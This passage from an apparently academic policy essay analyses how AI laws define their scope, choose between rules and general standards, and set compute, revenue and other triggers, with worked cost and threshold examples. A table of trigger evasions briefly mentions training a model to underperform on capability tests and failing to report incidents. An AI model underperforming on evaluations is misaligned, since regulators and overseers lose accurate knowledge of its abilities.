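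The Commission can also declare that a model poses systemic risk even if it falls below the Act's compute threshold, adjust that threshold, and, within limits, add uses to the high-risk list. Defossez and Napier dismiss such after-the-fact changes as "regulatory firefighting", which seems too harsh, since an adaptive law needs a power to correct its categories. But these powers apply to models and kinds of use, not to individual products. If the Commission declared the model inside the chatbot a systemic risk, the model's developer would have more duties, but the chatbot would stay in its category. National authorities can investigate a single product, but only once they learn that it has changed. The Act requires continuous risk management only from providers whose systems are already high-risk. Defossez and Napier are therefore right, but in a narrower sense than they intend. The Act's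 categories can change, but nobody has a clear duty to keep checking whether a minimal-risk system still belongs in its category.

### Models

A law that applies to models puts duties on the few companies that make them, before thousands of other firms build on those models. It can address dangerous abilities that no single use reveals, and it can require developers to supply information that a school or clinic using the model couldn't produce. It also works better for general-purpose models than a use-based law does, because lawmakers don't have to predict how the models will be used.

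*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a 2023 essay on the fast.ai website, likens a general-purpose model to a computer, which no manufacturer could make impossible to misuse for, say, writing a blackmail email. This is a good argument against a law that requires developers to prove that a model is harmless. It is a weaker one against the AI Act, which requires the developers of the most capable models to look for dangers and reduce them.

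Deciding which models a law should cover is harder. Legislators usually pick out the powerful ones with a compute threshold. This will work less well if, as Caputo (2025) warns, developers stop getting better models simply by scaling up the first stage of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers also now connect models to other software and run many small ones in parallel. A hundred small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, but a rule written for large models would cover none of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that has a skilled autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with that knowledge. A regulator who examined each model separately could miss the danger of using them together.

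Other firms modify models after release. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers requiring these firms to test modified models for new dangerous abilities and to report incidents. Alternatively, the law could require the original developer to build in safeguards and restrict certain modifications. That would keep the number of regulated companies small, but developers have little control over a model once anyone can download it.

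### Companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to the companies developing the most advanced AI. Their sample text covers any developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research into broadly capable AI. (Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's technology office, so it was not a government proposal.) They compare AI developers with banks rather than drugmakers. Regulators can approve a drug once because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run. American law regulates many financial firms as firms, often with stricter duties for larger ones.

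A law that applies to companies covers dangers that aren't properties of any model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or abolish the committee that was meant to prevent both. Such a law also doesn't need to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to tools, so demanding a full report after every change makes little sense. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require a covered company to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found in its models or systems, and to report big decisions in between. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, also wants policy to shift its focus from AI's outputs to the companies that build it and the people who control data and computing power.

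The obvious way to escape a law that applies only above a billion dollars of spending is to split one company into several that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for firms under common control, and that a sham would be easy to spot among the perhaps five to ten American companies at the frontier. Their answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread is weaker. If a firm that spends $50 million can one day build a model that helps to make a biological weapon, the law would not cover it. They admit that they have no very good solution beyond protecting critical infrastructure and perhaps restricting the possession of powerful models, though such restrictions would threaten personal liberty.

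The proposal works well as AI becomes more general, because it doesn't depend on what the AI is for, but it works badly as AI becomes cheaper. It also doesn't help a job applicant rejected by narrow software, and it is explicitly not intended to regulate narrow systems.

The American state laws combine conditions on the model with conditions on the developer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that California's and New York's laws place duties only on developers, and that state bills often identify those developers by training compute together with spending or revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this kind of mixture as a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the weaknesses of a model-based condition. A carefully scoped law can still impose weak duties. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American policy group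 ARI, objects that no existing law requires a frontier developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

### Effects

An effect-based law regulates a harm regardless of the technology that causes it. Much existing law works this way, including defamation and discrimination law. This approach is best suited to increasingly general AI, because an unfairly refused loan harms the applicant in the same way whether a clerk, a scoring formula or an AGI refused it.

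A law that applies to AI's harmful effects usually takes hold only after somebody has been harmed. That is tolerable for a bad loan decision, which a court can reverse, but not for a pandemic. It is also hard to prove who caused an effect when several parties contributed to it. If an AI office assistant wrongly fails a pupil, the teacher, the school, the assistant's maker and the developer of the underlying model all played a part.

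Legislators can also define the dangers that companies must guard against in advance by their effects, but then they have to choose which effects count. CSIS found that the American state bills on frontier AI set the threshold for catastrophe at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. A system that wrongly cut off 20,000 people's benefits would probably not meet any of the American definitions.

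No single choice covers both a decision about one pupil and a danger such as a pandemic. A law that applies to companies seems the best fit for dangers inside the laboratories, at least while few firms can afford to build the most capable models. For people affected by a decision, a law that applies to the decision and its effect will last longer than one that depends on how a vendor described its product. Duties based on the model are still useful, mainly to make developers pass on the information that everyone further down the supply chain needs.

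### Defining AI

The drafter has to define whatever the law applies to. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel reviewed one hundred official definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would cover a cheap calculator, and another third gave no definition.

Weitzel uses the definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act as his main example because it is the most common one. Most of its phrases exclude very little. An AI system operates with "varying levels of autonomy", which requires only some autonomy, and it "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system that never changes also qualifies. Its objectives can be "explicit or implicit", which helps the definition cover systems whose goals nobody wrote down. The verb "infers" accounts for almost everything the definition excludes. The system "infers" from its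 input how to generate outputs, and according to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, this rules out software that only follows rules written by people.

Two programs can make the same decisions even though only one counts as AI, which can look odd from the outside. Software that applies a bank manager's rule to refuse every applicant who earns less than €20,000 isn't AI, but a program that works out the same cut-off from past loans probably is.

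Article 3(63), on general-purpose models, is open-ended in a different way. The model must display "significant generality" and be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition sets no numerical threshold for these terms, so providers of middling models may dispute whether their models qualify. Training on large amounts of data is only an example, introduced by "including", so a developer can't escape the definition by inventing a different training method. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", which covers both models that people download and models that they use over the internet.

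Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the breadth of what it can do. It sets no upper limit on ability, so an AGI on sale in Europe would qualify without the Act having to mention AGI. The definition leaves out a system that can do only one dangerous task, such as designing toxins, even if it does that task far better than any person. A legislature that wants to regulate such systems has to cover them separately.

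### Defining AGI in a statute

A drafter might still want stricter duties to begin with AGI, and would then need to define it. Researchers and companies disagree about what counts as AGI, so lawyers would argue over it too, and a developer would have good reason to claim that its system fell short on at least one test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text avoids part of the problem by basing coverage on what the company is trying to do. It covers research with "the express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks, solves problems in several domains, and shows adaptability or reasoning at or above the level of "typical human cognition". A regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone had built such a model, and the word "foreseeable" prevents a company from escaping the law by denying that aim. But "typical human cognition" has no fixed reference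 point, as critics of the term AGI have pointed out, and this vagueness affects which spending counts. Suppose a firm spends $1.4 billion a year on AI, including $600 million on software that recommends products in its online shop. Only $800 million counts, which is too little for the law's duties to apply. If the shop team then switches to adapting the firm's general model, the whole $1.4 billion may count.

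A fashionable label is a poor way to define what a law covers, because its meaning can vary and change. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares three terms for the most advanced models: "dual-use foundation models" in an American executive order of 2023, the EU's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and "frontier models", which many researchers and companies use. The terms overlap but aren't synonyms. In September 2026, another executive order told American agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If that usage spreads, a statute on superintelligence might one day cover a spam filter. Drafters do better to replace the label with a description of the property that matters, whether that is the range of tasks, the ability to act without supervision or the developer's spending.

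### Technology neutrality

Drafters who avoid naming a technology often appeal to technology neutrality, which has at least three meanings. A law can be neutral because it regulates a result and lets people choose how to achieve it, as an emissions trading scheme limits carbon emissions and lets firms decide how to cut them. It can be neutral because it treats competing technologies alike, which was the main idea when the EU wrote the principle into its telecommunications law in 2002. It can also be neutral because its wording is general enough to cover technologies invented after it was drafted.

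The case for neutrality is clearest in laws that lacked it. Park mentions Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required at least three people to accompany a road vehicle, one of them carrying a red flag, and limited its speed to four miles an hour, or two in towns. A duty to drive without endangering others would have lasted far longer, but drivers in 1865 would not have known exactly how fast they could go.

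The senses of neutrality came into conflict during the last months of negotiation on the AI Act. France, Germany and Italy defended neutrality in the sense of regulating uses, objecting to tiers for foundation models because the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". Yet the part they opposed has kept the Act relevant to general-purpose AI, so departing from one sense of neutrality served another. Defossez and Napier call the Act's technology-neutral framework arguably its most important protection against obsolescence. That may be true of the definition in Article 3(1), but the Commission's 2021 proposal already had a neutral definition with purpose-based categories, and it wasn't enough.

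Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch legal scholar, has long argued that people who invoke technology neutrality should say which of its aims they mean, and that text abstract enough to last can be too abstract to give legal certainty. He combines neutral wording with tools such as layered legislation and sunset clauses. Paul Ohm, an American law professor, goes further and defends technology-specific laws in many cases because they go out of date. He argues that an outdated law forces elected representatives to reconsider the issue, while a neutral one leaves each new technology to agencies and courts. The AI Act partly supports Ohm's view, because governments and the Parliament began their two-year argument about general-purpose models only once the draft clearly did not fit them, but obsolescence helps only if the legislature responds in time.

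## Choosing between precise rules and general standards

A law that avoids naming a technology can still set its duties in very exact or very loose terms. Suppose a legislature wants developers to check new models for dangerous abilities. It could write, "A developer must put the regulator's 500 questions about toxins to each new model, and must not release a model that answers more than five correctly." This is a rule, a duty whose content the legislature fixes in advance. Or it could write, "A developer must take reasonable care not to release a model that could help somebody to kill large numbers of people." This is a general standard, a duty that states an aim and gets its content when a regulator or court applies it. (It has nothing to do with the technical standards that engineers write.)

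A developer can quickly check whether its model complies with the rule, but the rule doesn't cover a model that knows little about toxins but could shut down a hospital's computers. The general standard probably covers both dangers, but nobody can tell the developer in advance how much testing is reasonable.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an influential economic account by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow, distinguishes rules from general standards only by whether the law gets its content before people act or afterwards. How finely a law distinguishes between cases is a separate matter. A single speed limit for every road is a very crude rule, while tax codes are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if simply asked to set a fair tax, as Kaplow (1997) notes in a later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules*. Judges applying a general standard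 don't always weigh every relevant fact, because nobody pays for expert studies in a small case.

A law's wording also matters less than what people know in advance about how courts will apply it. Kaplow's example is a law that forbids firms to release "hazardous" substances into the water supply. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the law works almost like a rule that contains the study's list. A government could similarly make the meaning of "reasonable care" more certain by publishing test results that courts are likely to follow.

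### Why no wording settles every case

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why even a rule leaves some cases open. He imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or roller skates. Hart called this feature of general words their "open texture" and thought better drafting could reduce it but never remove it.

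Hart's two reasons were that drafters don't know every combination of facts the future will bring and, as a result, haven't decided what they want in the cases they failed to imagine. The people who banned vehicles from the park preferred quiet to cars. They never chose between quiet and a child's electric toy car, because nobody thought of one, so whoever applies the ban has to make that choice. Drafters can try to prevent this by defining "vehicle" rigidly, but Hart wrote that they then settle such questions "in advance, but also in the dark".

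A rule that bars employers from rejecting job applicants by automated means alone clearly covers software that scores CVs and sends refusal letters. It is harder to apply to a recruiter who asks a general assistant to pick the best ten of 200 applications, because no program has rejected the other 190 applicants but no person has read their CVs. General systems will probably produce many such cases, because users can divide a job between person and machine in ways drafters did not anticipate.

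The American legal theorist Lon Fuller doubted that words alone could settle even the clear cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his reply to an earlier version of Hart's argument. Fuller imagined a group of patriots wanting to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary language, but it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it. The hiring rule raises the same problem. An online form that refuses applications after the closing date rejects people automatically, though the legislature presumably wanted to stop machines from judging candidates, not from enforcing deadlines. A drafter can make such cases easier by adding a sentence that states the rule's purpose.

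Hart still thought rules work well where one feature of an act matters so much that other circumstances rarely change people's verdict, as with killing. The AI Act's ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material seems to fit this. Rules also suit conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, where it matters more that everyone makes the same choice than which choice they make. The form of a label on AI-made pictures is probably such a convention.

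Hart described two techniques for cases where the facts vary too much for a rule. A legislature can set a vague aim, such as "safe systems of work", and have an agency turn it into rules for each industry before anyone is punished. Or it can require reasonable care and leave the rest to the courts, so a firm may not learn what the law required until it loses a case.

Hart thought that a standard of reasonable care works where circumstances vary widely but are familiar from common experience. Most judges have driven a car and have some idea of what a careful driver does, but very few have supervised the training of a model. This favours having an agency write the detailed rules for duties inside AI laboratories. Courts are better placed to decide whether a teacher was careless in letting an AI assistant mark exam scripts.

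### What rules and general standards cost

Kaplow argues that a rule usually costs more to write, since somebody has to work out in advance what people should do. A general standard usually costs more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the judge who later reviews what they did. Each time somebody works out what the law requires therefore counts as an application, whether it is a court deciding a case or a company consulting its lawyers before a release.

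In this illustration, a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time somebody applies it, while a general standard costs 20 to write and 3 each time. After *n* applications, the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the standard 20 + 3*n*. The totals are equal at 40 applications, after which the rule is cheaper.

Suppose the technology changes so fast that the legislature needs five versions of the rule in ten years, at 100 each, while the general standard stays the same. The rule then costs 500 + *n* and becomes cheaper than the standard only after 240 applications.

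| Applications in ten years | General standard | Rule, one version | Rule, five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 110 | 510 |
| 40 | 140 | 140 | 540 |
| 100 | 320 | 200 | 600 |
| 240 | 740 | 340 | 740 |
| 1,000 | 3,020 | 1,100 | 1,500 |

Each additional version of a rule raises the break-even point by 50 applications, so frequent rewriting favors general standards. But the number of people who have to apply the law matters as much as the speed of change. Suppose the legislature rewrites a rule four times in ten years, making five versions. If five developers of the most capable models each consult the law four times a year, they apply it 200 times in that period. The general standard then costs 620 and the rule 700. If 10,000 employers each consult a law on hiring software once a year, they apply it 100,000 times, and the general standard costs 300,020 while the rule costs 100,500.

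That comparison leaves out the cost of learning each new version. If every rewrite costs each of the 10,000 employers a further 5 in retraining, the rule's total cost rises to 300,500 and it loses its advantage. Frequent changes to a rule that many people use can therefore be as expensive as vagueness. A legislature can avoid some of this expense by changing only the outdated wording.

General standards may also become easier to apply with use, since each court decision helps people predict the next one. Hart compared a line of precedents to the rules an agency writes. But precedents about AI may become outdated as quickly as rules do. A judgment on how closely a firm should have supervised a chatbot may be of little help to a firm whose AI agents work unattended for a week.

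### What the cost example leaves out

The example assumes that every application gives the right answer. Kaplow does consider that rules cover some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct, and these errors can outweigh the savings. Suppose an error costs 30, and a rule on a changing technology gives the wrong result in 10% of applications, compared with 5% for the general standard. Errors add an average of 3 to the cost of applying the rule and 1.5 to the cost of applying the standard, for totals of 4 and 4.5. Even a rule that the legislature writes only once then needs 160 applications to pay off, instead of 40. If the rule's error rate reaches 12%, no number of applications makes the rule pay off.

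General standards can also treat people unfairly. Two employers who use the same software in the same way may get different verdicts on "reasonable care" from two judges, and neither could have known the outcome beforehand. Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2024), in *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act*, point out that many legal thinkers regard predictability as a basic democratic value. They accept that AI law needs flexibility, but argue that the Act's ways of providing it, such as delegated acts and harmonised technical standards, make the law less predictable.

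Finally, a general standard gives power to whoever interprets it. Judges, agencies, engineers on a technical committee and a company's own lawyers may all have to decide what "reasonable" means, and voters chose few of them to do so. A rule leaves more of the decision to the legislature, which is a reason to prefer one even when it has greater disadvantages. An interpreter may also change its reading of the standard, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has done on greenhouse gases.

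### Two American statutes under new conditions

The US Clean Air Act defines an air pollutant very broadly, without listing individual gases. It requires the EPA to regulate pollutants from new vehicles if the agency judges that they contribute to air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. A group of private organisations petitioned the agency to regulate four greenhouse gases, including carbon dioxide. The EPA refused, arguing among other things that the Act gave it no such power.

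In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. *The Tenth Anniversary of Massachusetts v. EPA* (Levitan, 2017) quotes their finding that greenhouse gases "fit well within" the Act's "capacious definition". The majority thought the wording was deliberately broad to keep the Act from becoming obsolete. They required the EPA to apply the Act's own test of danger when deciding whether to limit the gases, but didn't order it to limit them. In 2009 the agency found that greenhouse gases endangered the public, and nearly all federal climate regulation came to depend on that finding.

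In February 2026 the EPA rescinded the finding, again on the grounds that the Act gives it no authority over greenhouse gases from vehicles. The Progressive's *The Grassroots Climate Lawyers Taking the EPA to Court* (2026), which is sympathetic to the opponents, notes that the Supreme Court had already rejected this argument in 2007. Health and environmental groups sued six days after the announcement. In September, Goldberg wrote that the agency's latest repeals put it in a position to abandon climate regulation completely, if the courts allow it (*EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation*, 2026). On 5 October, a federal appeals panel refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young people challenged it (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*, 2026). That refusal doesn't decide whether the repeal is lawful.

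The Act's broad words thus allowed an agency and the courts to extend the law to a problem its drafters hadn't listed, and later allowed another administration to try to withdraw that extension, both without a vote in Congress. A clause that named carbon dioxide would have been much harder to argue away, though Congress might never have passed one. A duty of "reasonable care" on AI developers could likewise be demanding under one government and require almost nothing under the next.

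The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 shows how a precise rule can become outdated. It required American police to get a warrant from a judge to read an email that a provider had stored for 180 days or less. For older emails, they could often use a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, if they notified the user. This made some sense in 1986, when storage was expensive and people downloaded the messages they wanted to keep, so a message still on the provider's computer after six months looked abandoned. Then free webmail led people to keep years of correspondence online, and the law gave the weakest protection to most of it.

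The judges had little room to interpret "180 days" in a way that suited webmail. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court relied on the Constitution instead. It held that the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over a customer's emails, and that the statute was unconstitutional to the extent it allowed otherwise. The court still let prosecutors use the roughly 27,000 emails in the case, because the investigators had relied on the statute in good faith. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to require warrants regardless of a message's age, but the Senate didn't pass the bill. This counts against Ohm's argument that outdated laws force legislators to reconsider, since Congress still hadn't corrected the 180-day rule thirty years after the law passed.

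These two cases suggest that broad wording lasts longer, but people tend to remember statutes that adapted or failed in striking ways. Some of the difference may also come from the subject matter. Larsson and colleagues mention that Sweden's Contracts Act of 1915 still works despite enormous changes in technology and business practice. Its general wording has surely helped, but people still make and break promises much as they did in 1915, while AI systems have changed far more in the past five years alone.

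### Mixed drafting

Most drafters can combine precise rules and general standards within one law, or even one sentence. Three common techniques pair a general standard with something more definite.

A law can state a general duty and list examples: "A developer must take reasonable care to prevent its models from causing serious harm, which includes testing them for the ability to design toxins and to break into computer networks." Kaplow treats such a partial list as a step towards a rule, because it gives people some guidance before they act. But developers may test only for the listed abilities. Courts may also interpret the general duty in light of the examples. A judge might decide that the duty doesn't cover a model that persuades pensioners to hand over their savings, because that harm is unlike toxins and hacking. Drafters can reduce this risk by choosing varied examples and stating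 that the list is incomplete.

A safe harbour protects anyone who follows a specified procedure. For example, a law could provide that a developer has taken reasonable care if it has completed the regulator's current test programme and has no evidence that its model is dangerous in some other way. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed a related scheme in which the legislature would set the principles, a new agency would work out the details and certify AI systems, and the courts would allocate responsibility when a system caused harm. Makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability, while those of uncertified systems would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had taken every precaution. A developer could still sell a product that the agency had not anticipated, but would bear the full risk.

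A safe harbour becomes dangerous when its procedure goes out of date, because firms stay protected even though its tests miss new dangers. The condition about other evidence in the sample sentence is meant to prevent this. It also makes firms' protection a little less certain, because a court has to decide what counts as evidence.

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the law draws from a simple fact unless somebody proves otherwise. For example, a law could say, "The regulator will presume that an AI system needs constant monitoring if it works for more than an hour without human approval, unless the provider shows that it cannot cause serious harm." The AI Act's presumption of conformity is also rebuttable, but it works in the firm's favour. The one-hour threshold will become outdated, just as the 180 days did. If office assistants routinely work unattended all day, the presumption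 will cover thousands of harmless ones, but their providers can rebut it by proving that they are harmless.

As written, however, the presumption only corrects the rule when it covers a system that doesn't need monitoring. A system that can do serious damage in ten minutes escapes the monitoring duty altogether, and its provider has no reason to point this out. The drafter should therefore add that the regulator may also require monitoring for a system that works for less than an hour, if the regulator can show that the system is dangerous. The one-hour threshold would then determine only who has to produce the evidence.

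### Who gains from vague duties

An important objection to general standards is that they favour firms with large legal departments. Suppose a legal opinion on what "reasonable care" requires costs €60,000. That is 10% of yearly revenue for a start-up that earns €600,000, but 0.001% for a company that earns €6 billion. The start-up may skip the opinion and risk liability, or decide not to offer the product. The large company can also afford to fight the early cases, which gives it more influence over the precedents that everyone else must follow. And since it knows its own costs better than any judge, it can claim that a precaution was unreasonably expensive when it wasn't.

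Vague standards can put small firms at a disadvantage, as the objection says, but so can detailed rules. Kaplow observes that people don't bother to learn complicated rules when doing so isn't worth the trouble. He doesn't think this is always bad. If a law prescribes routes for lorries with hazardous loads, most drivers can ignore it, and those who regularly carry such loads will learn it. A complicated AI rule could work in the same way if it applied only to a few specialist firms, but it would work badly if every school and small employer needed to understand it. Large companies can also more easily spare engineers to sit on the committees that write technical standards, so making rules precise doesn't remove their influence.

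Small firms probably gain most from a safe harbour. A ten-person company can follow the regulator's test programme without paying for a legal opinion, while a large company with an unusual product can ignore the programme and defend its own methods under the general duty. But this advantage depends on the programme staying short enough for a small firm to follow without a lawyer.

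## Setting the conditions that switch on stricter duties

A short test programme may suit a ten-person company, but it is too light for a developer training one of the most capable models in the world. A law that treats the two differently needs a trigger, meaning a condition that starts, changes or ends a duty when met. Triggers also let a legislature write duties for AGI into a law about today's AI, provided people can tell when the condition is met.

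California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, lists criteria for good triggers (full text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Each year a state department must recommend whether to update the law's main definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria mostly serve legal certainty, so a trigger can meet all of them and still be a poor guide to danger.

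| Trigger | What it measures | When it can start duties | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | Before training ends | Train more efficiently, or copy a larger model's abilities |
| Capability | Results on chosen tests | Once there is a model to test | Test with weak tools, or train the model to underperform |
| Revenue | The company's sales | The year after sales grow | Delay selling, or split the company |
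| Spending | The company's investment | Often before a model exists | Split the company, or relabel the spending |
| Users | How widely people use a product | After release | Sell through other firms |
| Incidents | Harm or near misses | After something goes wrong | Avoid looking, or fail to report |
| Economic effects | Changes in jobs or incomes | Months or years after release | Dispute the cause |
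| Designation | An authority's judgement | Whenever the authority acts | Withhold information, lobby or sue |

### Compute thresholds in force

Developers have to rent or build the machines for a large training run, so they know well before the model is finished roughly how much compute they will use. That makes a compute threshold one of the few triggers that can start duties before a dangerous model exists.

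Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A model is also classified this way if technical tests reveal such capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Under Article 52, a provider above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

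The American state laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a briefing by the law firm McDermott, notes that this matches the threshold in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which the United States has since revoked. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the number to a presidential decree, which also sets it at 10^26.

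California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share most of their definitions. All three count the original training run and any later training by the developer. They reserve their heaviest duties for "large" developers, whose revenue together with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. SB 53 already applies. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though large developers in Illinois don't need a published safety framework or an audit until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table applies the laws to four invented developers.

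| Largest model | Last year's revenue | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 operations | $20 billion | Systemic-risk duties | No duties |
| 2 × 10^26 operations | $300 million | Systemic-risk duties | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| 2 × 10^26 operations | $5 billion | Systemic-risk duties | The same, plus a safety framework and, in Illinois, yearly audits |
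| 8 × 10^24 operations, but as capable as the others | $5 billion | None, unless tests or a Commission decision bring it in | No duties |

The revenue condition matters even more than the table shows. In the New York and Illinois texts, the civil penalty for failing to report an incident applies only to large developers. The company with $300 million in revenue must report incidents, but those clauses set no fine if it doesn't.

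Even lawyers can lose track of these details. According to the National Law Review, the New York law also requires a training cost above $100 million and covers models produced by distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs). The rewritten text contains neither provision.

### Has the Commission's review changed the EU threshold?

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and hardware. By July 2025 several governments thought this was already necessary. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, and that experts including computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way for providers to rebut the classification.

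According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from February 2026 put the compute threshold among the year's priorities but moved the criteria for systemic risk to a list of less urgent work. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models would probably pass it within months. The amending regulation of July left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

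The review doesn't seem to have changed anything. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists 10^25 as the threshold in force in September 2026, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the same figure in October. The Commission has had the power to change the threshold since the Act took effect, and two large member states have pressed it to do so, yet the threshold is still the one negotiators agreed in December 2023. A duty to amend "when necessary" is weak if the body with the duty also decides when an amendment is necessary.

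### How a compute threshold ages

A fixed threshold ages because developers learn to get more ability out of the same compute. Suppose that the ability to plan and carry out a serious cyberattack first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. If training methods become *g* times more efficient each year, developers need only 10^26/*g*^*t* operations for the same ability after *t* years. That falls to 10^25 when *g*^*t* = 10, which gives

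*t* = ln(10) / ln(*g*).

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 3. Some analyses of newer models have produced much higher estimates, so the table also includes values of 6 and 16.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (*g*) | Years until 10^25 is enough | Date, if the ability first appears on 1 January 2027 |
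|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | February 2029 |
| 6 | 1.3 | April 2028 |
| 16 | 0.8 | October 2027 |

From those dates, a developer could build the dangerous model without reaching even the EU threshold. The model would fall below the American threshold much sooner, because it starts out right at it. At *g* = 3, a developer would need only 8 × 10^25 operations after about two and a half months. At *g* = 16, a developer could build a model with the same ability below the EU threshold before Illinois required its first audit.

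These results depend on the estimate of *g*, which comes from general performance tests. Dangerous abilities might spread more slowly, and not every developer knows the best methods. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a threshold that was accurate when proposed would be badly out of date by the time it applied, if the law took as long as the AI Act did.

The number of models above the threshold is also growing. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful now exceed 10^26, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, which would mean nearly doubling every year. The Illinois Senate Democrats' press release *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks* describes the law's targets as companies developing models such as ChatGPT and Claude, but by 2030 the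 threshold may also cover many models that nobody regards as advanced.

A legislator focused on the number of models would therefore raise the threshold, while one focused on what a model can do would lower it. They disagree about the law's purpose. If stricter duties are meant for the few leading developers, where unknown dangers are most likely to appear first, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. If the duties are meant to control a particular danger, the threshold should fall as models need less computing power to pose it. The demand from France and Germany makes sense only if the duties are meant for the leading developers.

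*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) mentions the idea of tying the threshold to the largest training runs, which may keep the number of regulated models manageable. Suppose the threshold is always a tenth of the largest run, and the largest run today uses 10^27 operations, so the threshold is 10^26. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months. After two years at that pace, the largest run would use 1.6 × 10^28 operations and the threshold would be 1.6 × 10^27. But with *g* = 3, an ability that once needed 10^26 operations would need only 1.1 × 10^25, which is 1/144 of the new threshold. A moving threshold therefore keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it stops covering some models with dangerous abilities that it once covered.

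Experts proposing international treaties disagree widely on the right threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which name thresholds. Those four would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and three of them would also require licences or monitoring, starting at between 10^22 and 10^25 operations.

### Getting around a compute threshold

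Defossez and Napier expect the fixed EU threshold to encourage regulatory arbitrage, in which firms arrange their work to fall outside the rules. Developers can do this without cheating. Ansari cites four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a trained model.

The remaining method is inference scaling, which means using more compute when the model runs instead of during training. A model can work through a problem at greater length, or attempt it many times and keep the best answer. Ansari's example is a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold, if it can take many. None of the threshold regimes he surveyed counts compute used at inference.

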